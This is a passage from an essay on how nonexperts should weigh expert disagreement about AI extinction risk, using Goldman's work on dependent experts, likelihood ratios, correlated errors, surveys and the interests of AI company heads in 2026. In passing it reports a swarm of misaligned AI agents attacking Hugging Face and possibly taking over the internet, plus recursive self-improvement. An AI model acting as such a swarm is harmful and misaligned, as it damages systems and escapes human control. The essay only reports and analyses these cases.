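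A novice can still catch some bad arguments. In the final survey, the sceptics said that extinction was unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants said that survival was unlikely because many separate things would have to go right. Listing steps can make almost any outcome look improbable. If extinction takes ten steps with a 90% chance each, its probability is only 35%. But someone else could divide survival into ten such steps and also get 35%, and both figures can't be right because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%. So a novice should give no weight to the number of steps until someone explains why they are all necessary and what happens if one fails.

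According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Another theoretical argument is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the sceptics would distrust it for the same reason.

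The Institute has proposed studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't. A clear result would help a nonexpert decide how much weight to give an argument like Carlsmith's, even if he could never judge its third step himself.

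## Counting experts who agree

If novices can't settle a dispute by weighing the arguments, they can count the experts on each side. Goldman notes that American courts did something similar from 1923 to 1993, when judges admitted scientific testimony only if its methods had gained general acceptance in the relevant field. Acceptance by other experts is still one of the things judges consider. In the AI dispute, the count usually comes from a survey or an open letter. How strongly the count supports a side depends on how the experts came to agree.

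### What a second believer adds

To explain his doubts about counting experts, Goldman first describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, because their answers are always the same as his. But a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the claim from hearing a thousand followers. The same is true of a rumour if everyone who repeats it got it from one source.

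Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another does. After hearing only the first expert, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(X given H) / P(X given not-H).

After hearing both, he should multiply them by P(X and Y given H) / P(X and Y given not-H), which equals

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)].

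The left-hand bracket measures the evidence from the first expert alone, so the right-hand bracket measures what the second expert adds. This second bracket is greater than 1 only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the first expert would believe the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Her belief then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The table shows how this factor changes when different people agree with her, and how confident a novice who began at 50% should then be.

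| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Combined ratio | Novice's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | | 2.7 | 73% |
| Always follows | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Follows 40% of the time, true or not | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Follows, but catches some errors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 80% |
| Equally good and fully independent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 88% |

The third row shows that a follower's opinion can be worthless as evidence even if the follower doesn't always agree with the person they follow. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". If ten experts of this modest quality were fully independent, their agreement would be evidence of about 18,000 to 1 in favor of their view. Nobody thinks ten AI researchers could settle the question of superintelligence by agreeing about it, so nobody really believes their opinions are independent in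 this sense.

Frequent agreement is not in itself a sign of copying. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time. Their opinions are still independent in the relevant sense if, given the truth of the matter, learning one person's opinion tells us nothing more about the other's.

A minority of experts can outweigh a majority if most of the majority are following someone else. Suppose every expert is right 70% of the time, so that one opinion is worth odds of 7 to 3. Twenty experts accept a claim, but nineteen of them follow the twentieth. Three others reject it after separate investigations. The twenty count as one opinion, which cancels one of the three rejections and leaves odds of (7/3)², or about 5 to 1, against the claim. Goldman's own example is creationism. He thinks a novice would have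 no reason to favour it over evolutionary biology even if creationists were more numerous.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between experts may assume there is none and count them. This seems a fair default for experts the novice knows nothing about, but it doesn't help much with AI, because the connections between the people who argue about it are easy to find.

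### Followers who choose their leader well

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that someone who depends wholly on an expert for a belief adds nothing to the case for it, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that Coady thinks followers may be good judges of experts. People who rely on a certain weather forecaster may know little about weather but a lot about which forecasters have been right. A newcomer who learns that sensible locals trust her has more reason to believe her when she predicts a cold day.

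Coady is right about this example, and a calculation shows how far the point goes. Suppose the novice thinks the leader is equally likely to be as good as the first expert above or useless, believing the claim half the time whether or not it is true. Her belief is then 0.65/0.40, or about 1.6, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose also that a follower never looks at the claim but endorses 90% of good leaders and 30% of useless ones. If the follower endorses her, the ratio rises to 0.435/0.21, or about 2.1.

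More endorsements from good judges would raise it further, but never above 2.7, which is what the leader's opinion would be worth if the novice were certain that she was good. Endorsements from independent experts have no such ceiling. Coady has therefore refuted the slogan that followers never count, but not Goldman's inequality. From the novice's point of view, this follower is still more likely to agree with the leader if the claim is true (67%) than if it is false (53%), because good leaders are more often right.

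When an engineer says she worries about AI because Hinton does, her statement is evidence of how engineers regard Hinton. A novice who already knows about Hinton's Nobel Prize learns little from that statement. The same is true when someone is relaxed about AI because LeCun is.

Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by how many experts agree, but he also sees some truth in Goldman's principle, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people state their opinions one after another. Once a few have agreed, it is reasonable for each newcomer to go along with them whatever her own evidence suggests, so the later opinions contain no new information. Huang's simulated scientists, who copied colleagues with lucky early records, had a similar problem.

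### Copying, checking and using the same method

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even dependent opinions usually deserve some weight. Alves and Posselt illustrate her view with two experts who separately read the same new book in their field and accept its main claim. The book is their only evidence, but each has used professional knowledge to judge it, so a novice who hears from both has more evidence than a novice who hears from one. Similarly, the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI all read the same text and still disagreed widely, so agreement among them would have deserved some weight.

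Lackey thinks the weight of a person's agreement depends on how that person relied on someone else. Barnett illustrates this with a student who can't do a logic problem on an exam and peeks at three classmates' answers. The student finds that Beth and Chad agree against Anna, but that Chad copied Beth. If Chad checked the answer before accepting it, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad has an even chance of finding a mistake when she makes one. When Chad keeps her answer, the odds that it is right rise from 5:1 to 10:1, or from 83% to 91%.

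Everyone agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copied blindly. Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. She thinks that because he isn't Beth's equal as a reasoner, the case doesn't show that an equal's opinion loses its weight when it depends on someone else's.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and everyone reasons equally well. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from the way it moves its head. Millions of other people go by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance, since one of the methods has failed on this bird and nothing indicates which. This holds even if the millions discovered the strut method separately. Their judgments count as one because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they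 would agree.

This seems to me the most useful idea in the debate for AI, if one replaces "certain to agree" with "likely to agree".

When researchers have the same training and reason in the same way, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion, even if they have never spoken to each other.

Barnett's test also explains how a very accurate person can add no new information. A student who copies the majority answer of three reliable friends may do better than any of them, but anyone who has heard the friends' answers already knows hers. A researcher who answers a survey by guessing what the field believes likewise adds nothing to the other experts' answers.

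### What a crowd is worth

Most experts fall somewhere between copying and full independence. In 1985 the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much a partly dependent group is worth. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity with equal precision, and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. Separate errors tend to cancel when someone averages the estimates, but errors that everybody shares do not. The average is only as precise as the average of

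n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and then stops rising.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 272 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 73 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the opinions of 2,778 people are worth about as much as those of ten independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth as much as those of 3.3. Adding one equally good expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise that total to 4.3, so a listener would learn far more from her than from another thousand members of the group.

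The formula assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated, which is never quite true. It also requires the correlation between experts' errors, and nobody can measure errors about extinction. Forecasts that can now be checked suggest that AI researchers share many errors. Most of those who forecast when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem erred in the same direction, as the wind energy specialists did about costs. A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low, therefore.

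### Three counts of experts on AI risk

People who cite expert opinion on extinction usually rely on a 2023 survey of AI researchers or a statement from the same year. A large study of risk specialists became another source in June 2026.

| | 2023 survey | 2026 Delphi study | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Researchers with papers at leading AI venues | Specialists in AI risk | No published list |
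| People who answered | 2,778, about 15% | 272, with a 20% response where the organisers could track it | Hundreds of researchers and executives signed |
| What they shared | Similar training and a year of news about ChatGPT | The literature on AI risk, and each other's answers | One sentence, and for later signers the earlier names |
| What they gave | Probabilities of extinction or similar | Probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 | Agreement |

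Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since half of the respondents said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Reporting that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" therefore wrongly implies that they agreed.

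Wording affected the answers too. Other respondents gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. That event is narrower than extinction from AI by any route, so it can't be more probable. Predicted dates also varied with wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. Many respondents probably had no settled view and formed one when asked.

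The median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey held a year before. One would expect such a shift if most of the profession was reacting to the same news. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this survey as the most recent large one, and its figures on extinction predate nearly all of AI's recent work in mathematics.

In the newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds. The specialists gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Such an event could leave nearly everyone alive, so the 10% is not a probability of extinction.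 The probabilities for the 18 risks also can't be added together, because a single disaster could belong to several of them.

The specialists came from a database of authors and conference participants, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts. Respondents also rated only the risks they knew about, and may have chosen to study those risks because they found them alarming.

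In the second and third rounds, everyone saw the earlier ratings and the reasons for them. This can improve the answers, because a specialist may notice an objection she had missed, but it also makes the final answers less independent. The organisers also pre-filled each person's previous answers, so keeping them took no effort. For a novice counting how many experts agree, the first round is therefore the better source, though the last may give the best single estimate.

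The margins of error in the Delphi study do not account for correlation between the experts' errors. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a range of 16.9% to 26.4%. That range shows how much the average might vary if different people were drawn from the same pool. If 100 people rated this risk and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the margin should be more than three times as wide, or about 16 points either way.

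The specialists' answers also suggest that they were not merely repeating a common view. When each picked three top concerns, no more than 27% chose any one risk, and the leading choices ranged from weapons to the loss of a shared sense of reality.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Since only supporters sign a statement, readers can't tell from the number of signatures what share of researchers agreed. In a field with tens of thousands of researchers, an organiser could probably find hundreds to sign a sentence on either side.

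Signing the statement also didn't commit anyone to a probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, as could Yudkowsky, who puts it far higher. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a poll that July, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The statement does refute the claim that only outsiders take extinction seriously, but a few signatures from prominent insiders were enough for that, and the rest added little.

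### Signs of independence that a novice can see

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can deserve extra weight. She may reach her conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she may hear the first expert's reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and find that his reasons withstand them. Novices can look for signs of either.

Agreement among experts is most informative when they reach it by different methods. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they think this consistency strengthens the signal. It does, but less than it would if the three methods were independent. People who trade in prediction markets read the surveys and the models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and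 incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

Having different employers and communities is a weaker sign that experts reached their views independently. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. A shared employer is therefore a reason to discount experts' agreement somewhat, but not to count it as one opinion. Agreement across employers doesn't guarantee independence either. The LEAP panel's four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts, perhaps because they had all read the same things.

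A nonexpert can also check whether two people who agree about one thing disagree about others. Christiano considers an AI takeover a serious danger, but he has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how it would happen. His concern is stronger evidence than that of someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky writes. Among the sceptics, LeCun and Marcus have long quarrelled in public, but both say that enlarging language models will not produce human-level intelligence. Neither can have adopted that view out of loyalty to the other. They could still both be wrong, and recent results have made their position harder to defend.

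### Experts who change their minds

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (2020), Bennington argues that an expert's opinion sometimes deserves extra weight because she used to hold the opposite one. The change has to look like a response to evidence, and the novice should see no sign of bias behind it. Bennington's examples include the physicist Richard Muller, a climate sceptic who came to accept that the planet is warming and that people are the main cause. Muller changed his mind after his own team re-examined the temperature records, so his new opinion came with a separate check of the data.

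Bennington contrasts him with Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has suggested that a piece of an alien craft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb is risking his reputation by going against the consensus, which might mean that he has strong evidence, but a taste for attention would explain it equally well.

Hinton and Bengio are the best-known experts to have changed their minds about AI risk. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio has written that he knew the arguments about dangerous AI for years before ChatGPT led him to take them seriously. Both had spent their careers on the technology they now warned about, so their warnings, unlike the opinions of the guru's followers, were not predictable from their work alone.

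Their changes of mind should still count as less than two independent ones, because they are old colleagues who shifted within months of each other after seeing the same products. LeCun saw those products too and did not change his mind. A listener who counts the experts who changed their minds should also count those who had the same evidence and did not, though journalists seldom write about them.

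Both men changed their minds mainly in response to how capable the new systems were. Their conversions are therefore good evidence that AI was advancing faster than experts had expected, which later results have confirmed. They are weaker evidence about whether capable machines would have harmful aims, because ChatGPT was much less informative about that.

At least one theorist also reversed himself. In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became MIRI to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years he decided that doing so could be disastrous. It counts in his favour that he gave up his own plan. The people who later learned the argument from him don't earn the same credit, because they didn't go through that reversal.

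Some people have moved the other way, such as the concerned participants in the eight-week project who lowered their estimates.

### Shared sources on every side

Many theorists who warn about AI first learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's essays or Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, write on the same online forums, and belong to or have worked with the effective altruism movement. Many experts in the 2022 tournament had ties to that movement, and most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship. Ten similar estimates from people with this much in common should count as perhaps two or three independent opinions.

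In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey explains why careful thought by the members of a group may not fix this. She discusses extreme cases such as cults, whose members judge the group's teachings using beliefs the group gave them. The more insular the community, the more easily its teachings survive its members' honest reflection. Researchers who worry about AI differ from cults in this respect, since they argue constantly and in public. But a milder version of the problem applies to any group whose members learned from one another what counts as a good argument.

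Practitioners' opinions are not fully independent either. They attend the same conferences, use the same methods and, within a company, see the same unpublished results. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s, yet the two disagree about the risk of extinction, so shared training doesn't determine what people conclude about it. It may determine what they notice. Engineers who feel safe because they have always been able to switch their systems off are all relying on one kind of evidence, so each additional engineer who agrees for that reason adds little.

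Superforecasters are also less independent than they look. They come from many professions and mostly have no connection with AI, but they tend to share a method. They start from how often similar things have happened and expect slow change. In 2022 that method led them as a group to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics, and it also underlies their low estimates of extinction risk. A median from 80 superforecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than 80 independent judgements would be.

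A listener can count the different reasons experts give instead of counting the experts. Some people worry because of the theoretical argument about goals, some because the systems they built surprised them, and some because of how present models behave in tests. Among sceptics, some rely on base rates, some on their experience that engineers find and fix faults as a technology develops, and some, like Narayanan and Kapoor, on how slowly institutions absorb new technology. These reasons overlap, and some are better than others. A specialist from an unconnected field who studied the question afresh might add a new reason, while another alignment theorist or superforecaster would hardly change the list.

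## Allowing for interests and self-selection

People who share an interest may agree because of it, just as people may agree because they rely on the same source. Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about AI risk has money, reputation or friendships at stake. A nonexpert can usually find out what a speaker stands to gain more easily than whether she is right, but deciding how much weight to give that interest is harder.

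### How interests distort honest opinions

Goldman's example of how an interest can bias a sincere opinion is the expert witness whom defendants regularly hire in certain kinds of lawsuit. She needs to give strong testimony to protect her reputation with future clients, and this may bias how she reads the evidence even if she believes everything she tells the court.

Goldman's best evidence is a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports on research sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of reports on research sponsored by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit figure is right, 38 out of 100 company reports should have been unfavourable, but only five were. Of the other 95, 33 (35%) were on drugs that deserved an unfavourable report. A reader who began by thinking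 that 38% of new drugs were poor therefore learns almost nothing from a company report that finds no fault, but should take one that does find fault very seriously.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone slanted the results, since companies may have paid mainly for research on drugs that already looked good, or left some bad results unpublished. Outsiders can rarely tell these explanations apart, and they face the same difficulty with opinions from AI companies.

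In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which both parties know that one of them is an expert and the other is not, and their interests differ enough to give the nonexpert some reason for doubt. One of his examples is a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was unavoidable. She can mislead the patient without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to tell. Her expertise makes her more likely to know the truth, but it also makes her omissions harder for the patient to notice.

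### What would the speaker have said anyway?

A listener can judge how much weight to give a statement from someone with a stake in the matter by asking how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company head has a 0.6 probability of warning of serious danger if the danger is real. If warnings are good for business, he might have a 0.5 probability of warning even if there is no danger. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so a listener who thought the danger 50% likely should move to only 55%. If he would lose customers or his job by warning, the warning is what lawyers call a statement against interest, and he might have only a 0.1 probability of giving it when there is no danger. The ratio is then 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the same listener should move to 86%.

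A sacrifice is good evidence that a speaker believes what she says, but she may still be mistaken. Suppose an expert would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not. If she says only what she believes, her warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the rewards for warning are large enough that she would warn 80% of the time even when she didn't believe in the danger, the ratio falls to 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. Removing the rewards would raise it back to 2 but no higher, because her judgement would be no better. The ratio of 6 therefore assumes good judgement as well as a sacrifice.

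Jacob Coxon resigned and decided to leave the AI industry altogether, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). He presumably gave up a well-paid career, so listeners have good reason to think he was sincere. But his sincerity adds little support to his prediction that humanity might be gone in five years, since nobody has shown good judgement on such questions.

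### What the company heads said in September 2026

The warnings from the top of the industry came within a week of one another. In *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In his commentary, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised one of Pachocki's points as a promise that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, though it could not solve the problem alone.

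Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. It gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was his fear of a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

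Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models, and he thought progress would still seem fast.

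Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to admit independent evaluators. The next day he said that the change would be worth its cost (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). In a longer statement, he warned that people could lose control of powerful systems and that a few organisations could end up with too much power over AI (summarised in Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Later in the month he told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

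### Advertising or restraint?

Cynics heard a sales pitch, since anyone who warns that his industry's products could take over the internet is also telling investors how powerful they are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage.

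OpenAI also gave the cynics some support. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by the company's own figure, AI agents now did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. Pachocki was describing this trend as a reason for caution, but it could also encourage investors to buy.

On the other reading, a call for restraint conflicts with the companies' commercial interest. They make money by releasing better models, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. The warnings also came during what Berkowitz describes as a surge of public and congressional outrage. An executive who wanted only to sell shares might have tried to calm people instead of telling them their fears were justified.

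Both readings can be true, since a worried executive can also notice that his proposal would help his company. It is more useful to apply the test to each part of the message.

| Part of Amodei's message | How it could help Anthropic | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing drastically faster | Impresses investors and customers | Very little |
| A swarm of agents could soon take over the internet | Makes the technology sound powerful | Frightens the public and invites regulation |
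| Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents | Makes the company seem candid | Gives critics and regulators evidence against it |
| All leading companies should slow down together | Protects the leader's position | Delays new products |
| Anthropic will admit outside evaluators now | Brings good publicity | Outsiders may find failures and report them |

The claim about speed is weak evidence, because a company would probably say its field was advancing rapidly even if it weren't. The admission about Anthropic's own incidents is stronger evidence. The call for a joint slowdown is hard to interpret, because a company would ask for rules that bound everyone whether it feared disaster or wanted to protect its lead.

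Sincere companies do have a reason to ask for joint rules. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. It notes that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for a company to believe.

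### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The clearest evidence that a company is sincere would be a sacrifice that its rivals don't make. In August, before any of these essays, OpenAI said it would slow development of its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. That is better evidence than its decision to rule out a share offering in 2026, which came as Altman raised safety concerns, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* notes that OpenAI had good commercial reasons to wait, since Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI was still burning cash. It would probably have delayed the offering whether or not Altman was worried.

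Companies have also kept some of their promises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that by 16 November the company had begun working with four outside organisations, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has begun similar work. Inspections cost a company much less than delaying a product, so this is only moderate evidence that either company would slow down when it mattered. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Altman's first post, still includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

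The cancer-drug study suggests a way to judge the evaluators themselves. A listener can count how often they publish unfavourable findings about the companies that give them access, and compare this with the record of testers who need no company's permission. If the evaluators with company access rarely found fault and the other testers often did, the evaluators' inspections would look more like publicity.

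It also helps to know what a speaker said before he had anything to gain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so he didn't adopt the concern to sell its shares. His support for a slowdown is newer. In his September essay he wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about how to make powerful ones safe. He changed his mind when models had become much more capable and his company had taken the lead, so the timing fits both a sincere explanation and a self-interested one. If Anthropic fell behind and Amodei still wanted limits on everyone, the self-interested explanation would be much weaker. If a court or a legislature ever published internal documents, they could also help by showing whether executives say the same things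 in private.

The November essay proposes laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. These limits would restrict the leading companies most, which supports reading the proposal as sincere. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but a listener should want outside confirmation of that.

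Taken together, the warnings might deserve a ratio of 1.5 or 2 on the claim that AI was advancing faster than its makers could safely manage. They deserve a lower ratio on the claim that AI will eventually destroy humanity, because company heads have no special experience with that question.

### What sceptics, academics and theorists stand to gain

Practitioners who dismiss the danger have interests of their own. Huang's company sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, so he would probably call predictions of doom harmful whether or not they were right. LeCun runs an AI company that strict rules could hold back, and he has long said that his rivals' language models are the wrong approach. But he was already making his argument about evolution and dominance in 2019, before he had this company. He had commercial interests then too, because he worked for Facebook, but he has at least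 kept the same opinion since changing employers.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly opposed the July statement on the day it came out, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports. He argued that preaching doom and centralising control of AI was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement anyway. His signature counts for more than that of a typical OpenAI or Anthropic employee, because he signed despite his boss's opposition, while their employers had endorsed the statement.

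Academics who take no money from AI companies are in a better position. Goldman says that a novice who knows of a distorting interest on only one side, and has nothing else to go on, may trust the unbiased expert more. But professors also need grants and have reputations to protect. Someone who has spent ten years saying that AI is overhyped, or predicting disaster, would find it embarrassing to change her mind.

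Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice can hardly detect them. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may come to habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and colleagues who do the same will not correct them. This could happen both among people who study how to control AI and among those who think its present harms deserve the money instead.

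Theorists who warn about AI often depend on donors who already think the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to sell. Theorists may care less about money than about friendship and standing, since someone who has worked for twenty years among people who share her fear could lose much of her social life by deciding it was unfounded. But the early warnings brought more ridicule than money, so a theorist who gave them twenty years ago deserves more credit for sincerity than someone who joins in now that publishers and television producers are interested.

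The most informative statements are often the ones a speaker would least like to make. A listener should pay close attention if Huang says that AI is more dangerous than he had thought, or if a MIRI researcher says that it is less dangerous than they had thought.

### People who already believed it

Interests affect what people say once they have a job, while self-selection affects who takes the job. Self-selection can lead nearly everyone in an office to agree about the danger even if none of them learned anything about it by working there.

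Suppose 200 of 1,000 engineers think AI is very dangerous. Half of those 200 apply to work at a new safety institute, and so do 2% of the other 800. The institute hires all 116 applicants, so 86% of its staff think AI is very dangerous when they start. A journalist who surveyed the staff a year later and found the same 86% might report that nearly nine in ten specialists were alarmed, but the figure would only reflect who had applied. A rise to 95% would be more interesting, though people can also change their minds to fit in with their colleagues.

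AI companies select people too. Someone who expects AI to remain a minor technology has little reason to devote a career to it, and someone who thinks building it is unforgivable will stay away or leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain mostly think AI is important and that their employer can build it responsibly. In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Anthropic's recruiting therefore partly explains its staff's concern about safety.

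Expectations about progress raise the same problem. Suppose a survey found that 90% of an AI company's staff and 40% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, although both groups agreed about what AI could already do.

In this invented case, the difference would have little to do with opinions of current systems. The staff might have seen unreleased results, or they might have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and a single survey couldn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to survey new employees on their first day and again a year later, along with people who had turned down the company's offers. If employees started near 40% and rose to 90%, their experience at the company would look like the cause, but if they started near 90%, selection would explain most of the gap.

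A self-selected group can still be right. The mathematical results of the past few months have supported those who expected rapid progress, whether or not that expectation led them to join an AI company. No such results exist for the aims of superintelligent machines, so nonexperts have less reason to trust a self-selected group on that subject.

Theorists select themselves as well. People who are convinced by the argument that AI will kill everyone may spend years writing about it, while those who find it weak usually go back to other work and publish nothing. The literature can then contain many answers to objections and few good objections, even if most careful readers were unconvinced. A novice should keep this in mind when theorists seem to have a reply to everything.

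### How far to discount

When a statement serves the speaker's interest and comes with no argument or evidence, a listener should treat it as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1 to 1.3. The ratio should seldom be below 1, because that would make the statement evidence for the opposite conclusion. If Huang would say AI was safe whether or not it was, his saying so isn't evidence either way. A ratio below 1 would make sense only if he were more likely to call AI safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe, for example because he was trying to cover something up.

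Listeners also have to apply the discount to both sides. Almost everyone in this dispute has some motive that a determined critic could find, and people tend to look for motives only in those they disagree with. If a listener cuts the value of a warning from 2 to 1.2 because the speaker runs an AI company, and does the same to a dismissal from another company head, the two still cancel out. He should rely less on their testimony, but the discount gives him no reason to favour either side. When many people have the same motive, such as owning stock in one company, he should also treat their agreement as partly a single opinion.

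Motives matter much less when a speaker gives reasons that others can check. Amodei argues that a swarm with greater abilities and a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. Even if Palihapitiya is right that Amodei wrote the essay to help Anthropic, the argument is just as strong, because its premises are about the agents and what more capable ones could do. A critic still has to say which premise is false. Amodei's motive does give readers a reason to look for facts he may have left out, and people with the opposite interest are often the best at finding them.

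## Combining the evidence into one judgement

Suppose a legislator's aide has a week to advise on a bill that would require AI companies to give outside testers access. She can't check the technical arguments, but she has notes on the experts' track records, arguments and interests, and on how much they agree. She wants to estimate the chance that a loss of control over AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. The weights and forecasts in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

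### Setting the weights

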